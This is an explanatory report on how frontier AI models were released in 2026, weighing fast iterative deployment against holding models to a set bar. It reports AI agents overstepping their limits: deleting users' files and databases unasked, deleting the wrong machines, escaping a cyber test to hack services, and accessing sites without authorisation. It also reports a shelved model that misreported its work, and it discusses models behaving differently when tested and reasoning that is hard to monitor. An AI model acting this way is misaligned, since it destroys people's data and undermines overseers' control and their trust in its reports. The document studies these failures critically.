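# Fast releases of frontier AI models with visible flaws: user trust, evaluation and staged rollout

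## How frontier models are released and why a new one can be uneven

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. In autumn 2026, the strongest public ones came from three American companies: OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT app; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. People use these models through a chat app, through agents that carry out long jobs on a computer (such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent), or through an API, which lets another company's software send requests to a model and get replies. API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word.

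Each company now releases new models weeks apart, and a new one can be brilliant at hard problems but tiresome to use for ordinary work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" at its release in September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). By mid-November the company had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers admired its unconventional solutions but complained of loops, abandoned assignments and confusing summaries. Rough edges are flaws like these that ordinary users notice soon after release. Whether a company should release a model with rough edges and fix it in use, or hold it back, depends largely on which flaws will last, and judging that requires some knowledge of how models are released.

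### From training to general release

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing, which gives it knowledge and skill but no consistent way of behaving. Post-training then shapes its behaviour using examples and rewards. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. At this point, the company alone normally decides whether to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing.

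A company's employees use a model well before the public does. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about new models, noted on 1 August that OpenAI had set an internal version of Astra to work on ten open mathematical problems, a month before the public release. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that its engineers used Claude Fable 5.2 before release for software migrations it calls otherwise infeasible. Companies can also use records of internal work to test new models. In an OpenAI simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This resembles deployment simulation, in which a company uses an unreleased model to regenerate replies in past real conversations and estimate how often the model will misbehave.

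The laboratory also runs formal tests while the model is in internal use. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Others measure alignment, or whether the model does what its developers and users intend. The company publishes the results in a system card when it releases the model. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

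A company's safety staff can stop a model at this stage, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was holding the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the outcome but objected that a private company should not make the decision. Companies do work under some outside rules. In May OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

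Early access, in which chosen outsiders such as business customers, reviewers and independent evaluators use a model before the public does, usually overlaps with the last tests. These outsiders can report faults, but the company decides what to do about them, and it may change the model while they are still trying it. According to Keverenge, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the company made substantial changes to GPT-6.2 in the final three to four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed them.

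A release can be sudden or gradual. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a rollout to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to paying ChatGPT users and API customers "over the coming days". Willison had no access on 3 September but had it by the 5th. Astra was off by default for large organisations, so their administrators had to turn it on. GPT-6.2 Astra was released faster. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that subscribers on four ChatGPT plans could use it from launch day.

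Staged release, strictly speaking, means giving a model to successively larger groups, with a decision between one group and the next. A rollout completed in two or three days leaves little time for such a decision. Google came closer to staged release with two of its models. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the laboratories, Gemini 4 Argon went first to selected users (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), and so did the next model up, Gemini 4 Carbon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). A limited release also allows an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen users who get the new version with the rest, who keep the old one.

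Anthropic decides who can use its models according to risk. It first limited its Mythos model to a handful of organisations because it judged the model too disruptive for wider release. Less than three months later it released a public version, Fable 5, with added safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology, while only vetted partners can use Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the same arrangement for version 5.1.

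After general release, the company can still roll back an update, withdrawing it and restoring the earlier version. Governments can also intervene, as when Anthropic pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). More often, the company keeps changing the product. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it planned to loosen some cybersecurity safeguards within weeks, and to turn on by default a feature that lets the model keep notes during long jobs in Codex. Two people using "GPT-6 Astra" a month apart may therefore see different behaviour. Researchers who want to repeat a test need a snapshot, which is a dated version of the model that doesn't change.

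### The pace in autumn 2026

In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The table lists three of those four models alongside the main OpenAI and Anthropic releases.

| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it at first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | All users; Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners | Axios |
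| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations, then paying users | OpenAI; Axios |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Selected users | Artificial Analysis |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected users | Artificial Analysis |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | All users; Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations | Anthropic |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Paying users and API customers | Rojas |
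| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Users of the Gemini app, among others | Artificial Analysis |

Fable 5.1's successor arrived after 69 days, and GPT-6 Astra's after 75. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app, seven weeks after Argon's debut. These intervals don't count smaller models released in between, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. At this pace, an outside tester who needs two months to study a model will publish at about the time the company replaces it. A company may also find it easier to fix a fault in the next model than in the current one.

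### Why a strong model can be weak at ordinary work

GPT-6 Astra's launch figures show an uneven advance over GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra, up from 83.0% for Sol. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines benchmarks from several fields, the two models were nearly level, at 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol. This kind of unevenness has four likely causes. One is supported by good evidence, and the other three are largely inference.

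Post-training works best where a computer can grade the result. It can check whether a program passes its tests or a numerical answer is correct, so a laboratory can run millions of graded attempts without a person reading any. Clear explanation and good taste are harder to score. If the grader checks only whether the code runs, a clear closing summary and an unreadable one receive the same reward, so the training does not make clear summaries more likely.

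This may explain the rough edges of the 2026 models, but that is an inference, since the companies do not publish what they reward. The launch scores loosely fit the explanation. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a finished program does, rose from 55.9% to 88.0%. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, where quality is more a matter of judgement, success rose from 47.4% to 50.0%. But scores on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%, even though programming is among the easiest kinds of work to check.

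A second cause is that one update may combine new training data, new rewards, revised instructions and stricter safeguards, each made and tested by a different team. If ten changes are tested only separately, all 45 possible pairs go untested. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users. For the models of autumn 2026 this explanation remains an inference, though there is evidence that improving one aspect of a model can worsen another. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because the model could solve problems in fewer written steps. Using fewer steps saves users time and money but leaves less reasoning for a monitor to read.

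The harness and the default settings are the best-supported cause of uneven performance. A harness is the software that gives a model instructions, tools and memory during a task or test. Willison noted that on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% in the standard one. The adapted harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, so the model could build on earlier work. It also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

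Smaller differences in setup can also give customers worse results than an accurate published score suggests. Most frontier models have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering, and more effort does not always improve the result. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% on GDP.pdf, a visual reasoning test, at high effort and 28.0% at the next setting up. OpenAI warns that its published scores come from a research environment or the API, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its instructions and tools differ.

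The fourth cause, also inferred, is a shortage of computing capacity for serving, which means running a model for its users. A company with too few chips can impose limits, lower the default effort or send requests that look easy to a smaller model, and any of these can make the model seem less capable. Keverenge reported that OpenAI keeps its fastest service, Ultrafast, for subscribers paying $200 or $500, and that only the $500 group can use GPT-6.2 Astra at that speed. OpenAI also says that monitoring Astra for misbehaviour in public use takes significant computing power. Both facts fit a shortage, but a company with chips to spare might also charge extra for speed.

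### Sorting flaws by what removes them

The same complaint can have very different causes. If a model keeps stopping before a job is done, a server may be cutting off its output, or the model may have a standing instruction to save tokens. The user may be writing requests in a style that suited the previous model, or the model may have learned in training to call a job finished too early. It is therefore more useful to sort flaws by what has to change to fix them than by what the user sees.

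Engineers can fix serving software, the code that runs the model and delivers its replies, without changing the model. They can also change settings, instructions and the rest of the harness without changing the model, often within hours. Users' habits take longer to change. For example, some people will use the most powerful model for everyday tasks, although OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Only more training or a different model can remove a fault in the trained model itself.

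A transient flaw is one that goes away without retraining, either because someone repairs the serving, settings or instructions, or because users adapt. For example, a new model's replies might break off mid-sentence during its first week because someone set the length limit too low. An engineer can fix this by raising the limit, without changing the model.

A lasting flaw is in the trained model itself and stays until the company retrains or replaces the model. In another invented case, a model reports that it has checked a whole workbook when it has read only the first sheet. It does this in every app and at every effort setting, even when explicitly told to read all the sheets.

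Adapting to a new model solves a problem only if the user's habits caused it. Someone who learns to double-check a model that invents figures has found a workaround, but the model still has the flaw.

Software can also limit a lasting flaw without removing it. On OpenAI's internal test of safe computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 22.0%. The rate fell to 4.3% with Auto-review, a Codex feature that can refuse an agent's actions. The model was the same in both runs, so a developer who uses it without such a check should expect a rate closer to 22.0%.

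A fault that lasts in one model may be absent from the next. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. Without the safeguards used in the public product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because, as Jackson described it, the model was more inclined to overstep its task. The two results come from different tests, so they cannot show that the same fault returned, but they suggest that a kind of fault can disappear from one model and reappear in its successor within a month.

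## The case for releasing early and repairing in use

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. The company releases a system, watches how people use it, and applies what it learns to improve that system and the next one. The idea goes back to GPT-2, a text-writing model from 2019. OpenAI at first published only a smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions over the rest of that year. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, made a fuller argument in his essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Altman wanted to approach it through gradual releases, so that OpenAI could learn from each one and the public and governments had time to adapt.

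OpenAI later came to see its handling of GPT-2 as too cautious. In a 2025 statement quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. On that view, developers can only rehearse for the jump, so they treat today's weak systems with more care than those systems need. OpenAI now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to "learn from the current system". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputed this history and replied that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, a company can release in steps without releasing early, because it can take months over each step.

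Altman restated the idea in 2026 in a document called *Our Principles*. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* takes its title from that document's promise to learn and correct quickly. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI says more specifically that it is "starting conservatively and improving based on what we learn from real-world use" with its new cybersecurity safeguards. These block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as the previous safeguards, and therefore also obstruct some harmless work. OpenAI planned to reduce that obstruction as it learned, so users would get too many refusals at first. This reasoning does not support the different policy of releasing a model with loose limits and tightening them after an accident.

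The case for early release rests on four arguments, and each can succeed or fail separately.

### Real use exposes faults that nobody thought to test for

Releasing a model can reveal failures that testers didn't think to look for, because users bring their own files, habits and troubles. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

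User reports can also help engineers find faults in the serving software. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes a feedback command that let the Codex team trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. With better tools and users' help, the team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

Developers can use complaints about one model to test the next. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested it on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5.

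Real use can also take place inside the company, before public release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for long tasks and gave to a limited number of employees. Their work exposed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests. Employees can therefore find some of these faults before customers do, but they are a narrow sample, and few of them are likely to use ChatGPT as the people who wrote to Altman did.

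### Smaller steps give society time to adjust

A hospital or a court cannot easily plan for a system that nobody there has used. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, institutions meet new problems while they are still manageable. A laboratory that worked in private for three years before releasing a model would present institutions with a much larger change.

The case for releasing early assumes that progress is gradual, so OpenAI's change of mind about AGI matters a great deal to it. A precaution against an uncertain danger can be sensible even if the danger never appears, and Mowshowitz warned against concluding that OpenAI merely "looked silly" over GPT-2 without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake.

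The argument also depends on having enough time between releases. At the pace of autumn 2026, an organisation that takes six months to approve new software would fall two models behind. A modest gain in ability can come with a large change in what the software is allowed to do. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that a chatbot's bad answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, while an agent with permission to delete files can act on its own mistake.

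Some institutions have adapted by asking for slower releases. In June 2026, OpenAI planned to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first at the Trump administration's request, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

### Users get new abilities at once

Delaying a model with obvious flaws also keeps its improvements from users. On HealthBench Professional, a test of how well a model helps clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5, up from 51.8 for GPT-5.5. If OpenAI had spent two more months improving the model's manner, clinicians would have had weaker help during that time. OpenAI made a similar argument about security. It judged GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing software weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks, and warned that this advantage for defenders might shrink as models improve at attacking.

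Altman defended this trade-off when GPT-6.2 came out in November, in a statement reproduced in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called the new models very smart but admitted that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with", and promised to prioritise this in upcoming releases. He wrote that the models' abilities were extraordinary, even if using them took "a little extra work". Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, added that $20 a month now bought access to a model that surpassed the best human intelligence in some domains.

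Users therefore do some extra work now to get abilities they would otherwise have to wait for. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. If a confusing summary takes ten more minutes to read, an engineer who has just avoided two days of hunting for a software fault will hardly mind, but someone who wanted a short email tidied has lost more time than the model saved. Altman promised improvement in later releases, not a change to GPT-6.2's settings, which suggests that OpenAI saw at least part of the problem as a lasting flaw.

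Mowshowitz judged the feedback on Astra to be mostly negative. He thought the model could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. That flaw is more serious than an unpleasant manner, because extra work is little help to people who can't tell that the model has solved the wrong problem. His evidence comes largely from people who post about new models, so it cannot show how typical subscribers fared.

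### A laboratory that waits can lose customers

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to wide praise. Early in December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, putting improvements to ChatGPT ahead of advertising and other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. A rival's success can quickly change a laboratory's priorities, but the memo is not evidence that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 too early, since it also moved effort into improving the product.

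Google planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but abandoned the model because it missed internal targets, according to 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Waiting left Google with a Pro model from February while OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagships. Some Gemini users began to doubt that the next Pro model would ever appear, according to TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’*.

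When Gemini 4 Argon finally came out on 30 September, some Google employees had doubts about it. People familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the model did well on benchmarks but struggled with some programming tasks in employees' own work. One person singled out front-end design, which determines how an app or website looks and responds. The Star's *Google grapples with employee scepticism about new Gemini 4* (2026) reported that some employees thought Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra were improving faster. Google called the claims of poor performance inaccurate. An employee who knew the model's development said that people inside the company broadly agreed it belonged at the frontier.

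The release mattered a great deal to Google, whose Gemini models run inside Search, Maps, Gmail and Chrome, each with more than a billion users. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布旗舰AI模型Gemini 4 Argon 内部质疑编程实战表现* (2026) reported that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave up their gains for the day after Bloomberg described the doubts, then rose about 1.7% in after-hours trading once the model was out. One day's trading is weak evidence of what investors want. Google said its AI products had kept gaining users without a new Pro model. It can probably wait longer to release one than a company whose users have to seek out its app, because people already use Search and Gmail.

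Commercial pressure explains laboratories' early releases better than it justifies them. Users benefit from OpenAI releasing a model before Google only if that model is worth using.

### Who pays for the errors

Critics say early release turns customers into unpaid testers. Customers pay for the product, find its faults and deal with the harm from its errors, while the company keeps much of the benefit of what it learns. Defenders reply that companies catch and reverse faults quickly, and that dissatisfied users can stay on an older model.

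The launch of GPT-5.6 somewhat supports the claim about speed. OpenAI released it alongside ChatGPT Work, part of a plan to merge ChatGPT and Codex into one workspace. Users complained that the highest effort setting used up their allowances, that familiar chats and projects were hard to find, and that some multi-agent jobs worked less well than before. Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said his colleagues had spent 24 hours reading feedback and studying how people used the product. They reset usage limits twice in one day, began changing the default settings, and promised a larger update for the following week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*.

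OpenAI could repair these problems quickly because they lay in settings and software it controlled, and it could give back the allowances that users had lost. Reversing a fault quickly requires someone to notice it and trace its cause, and a working earlier version or setting to restore. Reversal is enough only if the harm stops when the fault is fixed, because restoring the old model does not help someone who has already acted on bad advice.

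Users can stay on an older model only if the company keeps it available, and OpenAI removed several models when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users must also control which model does the work. In one case, Claude wiped a developer's 700 GB home directory while the developer was testing safeguards against deletion. Anthropic's safety software had automatically switched the job to a lesser model, Opus 4.8, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* raised the possibility that the switch contributed.

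Users also need to be told about a fault before they rely on the model. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports help researchers and future users, but they may come too late for people deciding whether to use a model that the company will replace within weeks.

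### When an agent deletes the data

Both answers fail when an agent's action can't be undone. On 10 July 2026, the day after GPT-5.6's general release, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory, which holds a user's personal data. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the main agent had given part of a job to a sub-agent, which got a location wrong during a cleanup and ran a command to delete the whole directory. Shumer stopped the deletion partway through.

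Three days later the developer Bruno Lemos reported that the model had wiped his production database, the live data behind an app. He had asked only for a small set of test data, according to *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026). The model produced it, ran its tests and then began clearing data without being asked. Another developer, Joey Kudish, reported a similar unrequested cleanup. Kudish recovered from backups, and Lemos had made a manual backup an hour before the loss.

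Sottiaux explained the cause on 16 July, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Most of the deletions happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers without Auto-review or a sandbox, which limits the files an agent can reach. The model tried to redirect $HOME, the setting for the home directory's location, to a temporary folder, but deleted the real home directory by mistake. Sottiaux said this happened "extremely rarely" but was unacceptable even in full-access mode, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

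Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that OpenAI had patched the fault by 20 August. That was six weeks after the model's release and two weeks before GPT-6 Astra's. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* listed new instructions against reusing settings such as $HOME, stronger checks on deletion commands, and further reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. These repairs could not restore deleted files. The extra training suggests that OpenAI regarded part of the problem as a lasting flaw.

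The case also weakens the claim that only public use could have exposed the danger. OpenAI had already used deployment simulation to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on internal coding work. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, although the absolute rate was low. In one real internal case, a user authorised the deletion of virtual machines 1, 2 and 3, which are simulated computers on a remote server. The model couldn't find them, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their running programs and forcibly removed working files. Public use revealed the specific $HOME error, but OpenAI already knew that the model tended to treat whatever the user had not clearly forbidden as allowed.

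OpenAI had also changed how it protected users' work. It had released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful about overwriting that work, but it trained GPT-5.6 to take that care without them, while also making it more autonomous. On a test of whether models leave users' changes alone, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5. The old instructions might not have prevented the July deletions, since a misdirected cleanup is a different mistake from overwriting, but new instructions were among the first repairs Sottiaux announced.

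OpenAI advised users to supervise long coding jobs, and it had described the model's overreach in a preview system card two weeks before the general release (Сизов, 2026, *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*). But a warning in a long technical document is easy to miss. More of the people at risk would see it if it appeared when they switched on full access. OpenAI later began guiding users towards safer permission settings.

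The handful of public complaints are too few to show how often the model deleted files, and Сизов cautioned that other factors might have contributed. Sottiaux may well be right that this happens "extremely rarely." But rarity is less reassuring for deletions than for confusing summaries, because a confusing summary wastes a minute or two, while one deletion can destroy years of work.

Users reported similar damage from models released before and after GPT-5.6. In a forum thread called *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student reported that Codex, running the older GPT-5.4, deleted about 700 GB from across the drive when asked to remove unnecessary files from one project. The student suggested that OpenAI add safeguards for particular folders. After the August repair, another user, lasertiger, blamed the later GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 of damage in *Told to reboot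 a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. These are individual accounts, but if they are accurate, neither moving to an older model nor waiting for the next one would have avoided this kind of loss.

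## The case for holding a model back until it meets a set bar

If OpenAI had held GPT-5.6 back until it reliably requested confirmation before deleting anything, it would not have deleted Matt Shumer's home directory. That is the simplest argument for a bar, a condition a model must meet before release. But people want slower releases for different reasons, and a bar that addresses some of those reasons may do little for others.

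### Stable tools and trustworthy agents

Some users and developers want a model to stay the same for long enough to be worth learning. Suppose a small firm has written 40 sets of instructions for one model and needs half an hour to retest each set when a new model replaces it. Each replacement takes 20 hours of work, or about 100 hours a year at the autumn 2026 pace of roughly one new flagship every ten weeks from the same company. The firm would prefer fewer, more mature releases even if every model were perfectly safe.

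Developers disagree about this. In *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) wrote that OpenAI is "clearly run like a startup that can pivot on a dime", and imagined its programmers still finishing products hours before announcing them. That might worry a firm that depends on OpenAI's models. But Reece was not asking for a slower pace, and he expected the delay of GPT-6.1 to disappoint people.

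Safety researchers and some laboratory staff fear that a model will do things nobody authorised or give a false account of its work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that the company wanted to be "extremely confident that we understand the range of capabilities" of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In September, after former researchers issued warnings and some employees resigned, Altman talked to staff about a voluntary pause alongside rival laboratories (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

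People with these fears would prefer a clumsy model that reports its failures over a polished one that hides them. A company could satisfy them by releasing a safe model every month, but the small firm would then spend 240 hours a year retesting.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model was due in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

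Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within what the user had approved, which OpenAI calls scope authorization. It would go ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

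Acting without permission and leaving actions out of reports are each more serious when they occur together. If an agent emails a customer without permission but mentions the email in its closing report, the user can write to the customer and explain. If the report omits the email, the user may learn of it only when the customer complains. Jackson also considered the combination potentially dangerous.

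Jain spoke of "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain also wanted development to be safe both inside the company and after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). An agent can do damage even before release. A week before the delay was announced, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

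Zeff reported that the shelved model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. Its greater persistence probably contributed to both its success on long tasks and its overstepping, since a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more likely to work around a restriction.

After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, users still had GPT-6 Astra. They also had GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI had released the week before, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The next public Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. OpenAI had said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which suggests that it regarded GPT-6.1 Astra's faults as lasting flaws. If new instructions or tighter permissions had been enough, it could have released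 the model with those.

### The August slowdown and its cost

OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer. In July, its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It checked each kind of work before that work resumed.

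On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its policy required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, when the company described the changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

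OpenAI did not publish a total cost, but wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for monitored work, not to its total computing. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but the break-in would have led to that cost even without a slowdown.

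The lost research may have mattered more than either. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). Agents therefore accounted for about three-quarters of all workdays. Restricting them delays a lot of research, even if an agent gets less done in a day than a person does.

eWeek expected customers to wait longer for new agents as a result. The wait for Astra turned out to be short: its first outside users had it on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced the finding.

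### What a usable bar needs

Staff and outsiders can hold a company to a bar only if they can tell whether a model has met it. The bar needs a named behaviour, a way of measuring it, a threshold, and someone with the power to block the release. For example, a laboratory that wants readable summaries could ask 200 programmers to read a model's summaries and describe what it had changed in the code. It could require 90% of the descriptions to be right, and let the head of testing block the release if fewer were. Without the 90% figure, managers in a hurry could call any result good enough.

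OpenAI's rules and decisions include some parts of a set bar. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets levels of dangerous ability, the highest being Critical. The August changes added a rule for monitoring training and tests. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed thresholds for all laboratories to share.

| Rule or decision | Behaviour or ability | Measure | Threshold | Who can block |
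|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level for hacking | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | OpenAI's tests and expert assessments | A description in words | OpenAI's leadership |
| August monitoring rule | Unauthorised access, data theft, destruction, defeating safeguards | Automated monitors | A top-priority alert that staff cannot show to be false within 30 minutes | Safety, security and research teams |
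| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission | OpenAI's alignment tests | No figure reported | OpenAI |
| Shared proposal | How well people can monitor a model | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Nobody named |

The August rule comes closest to having all four parts, but it governs whether training or testing may continue, and a model could meet it throughout and still be unfit for release. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, that Astra had reached the Critical level, but still began releasing it to the public two days later, with stronger safeguards. This was consistent with the framework, which requires more protection as a model's abilities grow. Twelve developers have published safety policies with capability thresholds of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

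OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it tended to behave, which a capability threshold does not measure. Neither Beaumont nor Gangwar reported a score or a pass mark. Jain compared the model with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests a possible rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one. Such a rule would need care because test scores vary by chance. If it allowed each model to be slightly worse than its predecessor, within the margin of error, the losses could add up to a large decline over five releases.

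It also matters who can block a release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The leaders who can stop a release are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. They did stop GPT-6.1 Astra, so the arrangement can work, but Jackson's objection to leaving the decision with a private company applies to this part of the process.

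### OpenAI's November account and a shared threshold

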